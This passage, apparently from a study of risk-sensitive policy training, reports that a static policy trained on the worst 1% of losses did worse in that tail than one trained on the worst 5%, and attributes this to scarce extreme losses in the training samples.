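At $\alpha=0.01$ there is direct evidence that training missed the optimum, even for the static objective, which needs no critic. The static policy trained to minimise the average loss in the worst 1% of cases had an average loss of 9.42 in those cases. On the same kind of test paths, the static policy trained for the worst 5% had an average loss of 5.26 in its worst 1%. The study attributes the poor result to the small number of extreme losses in the training samples.
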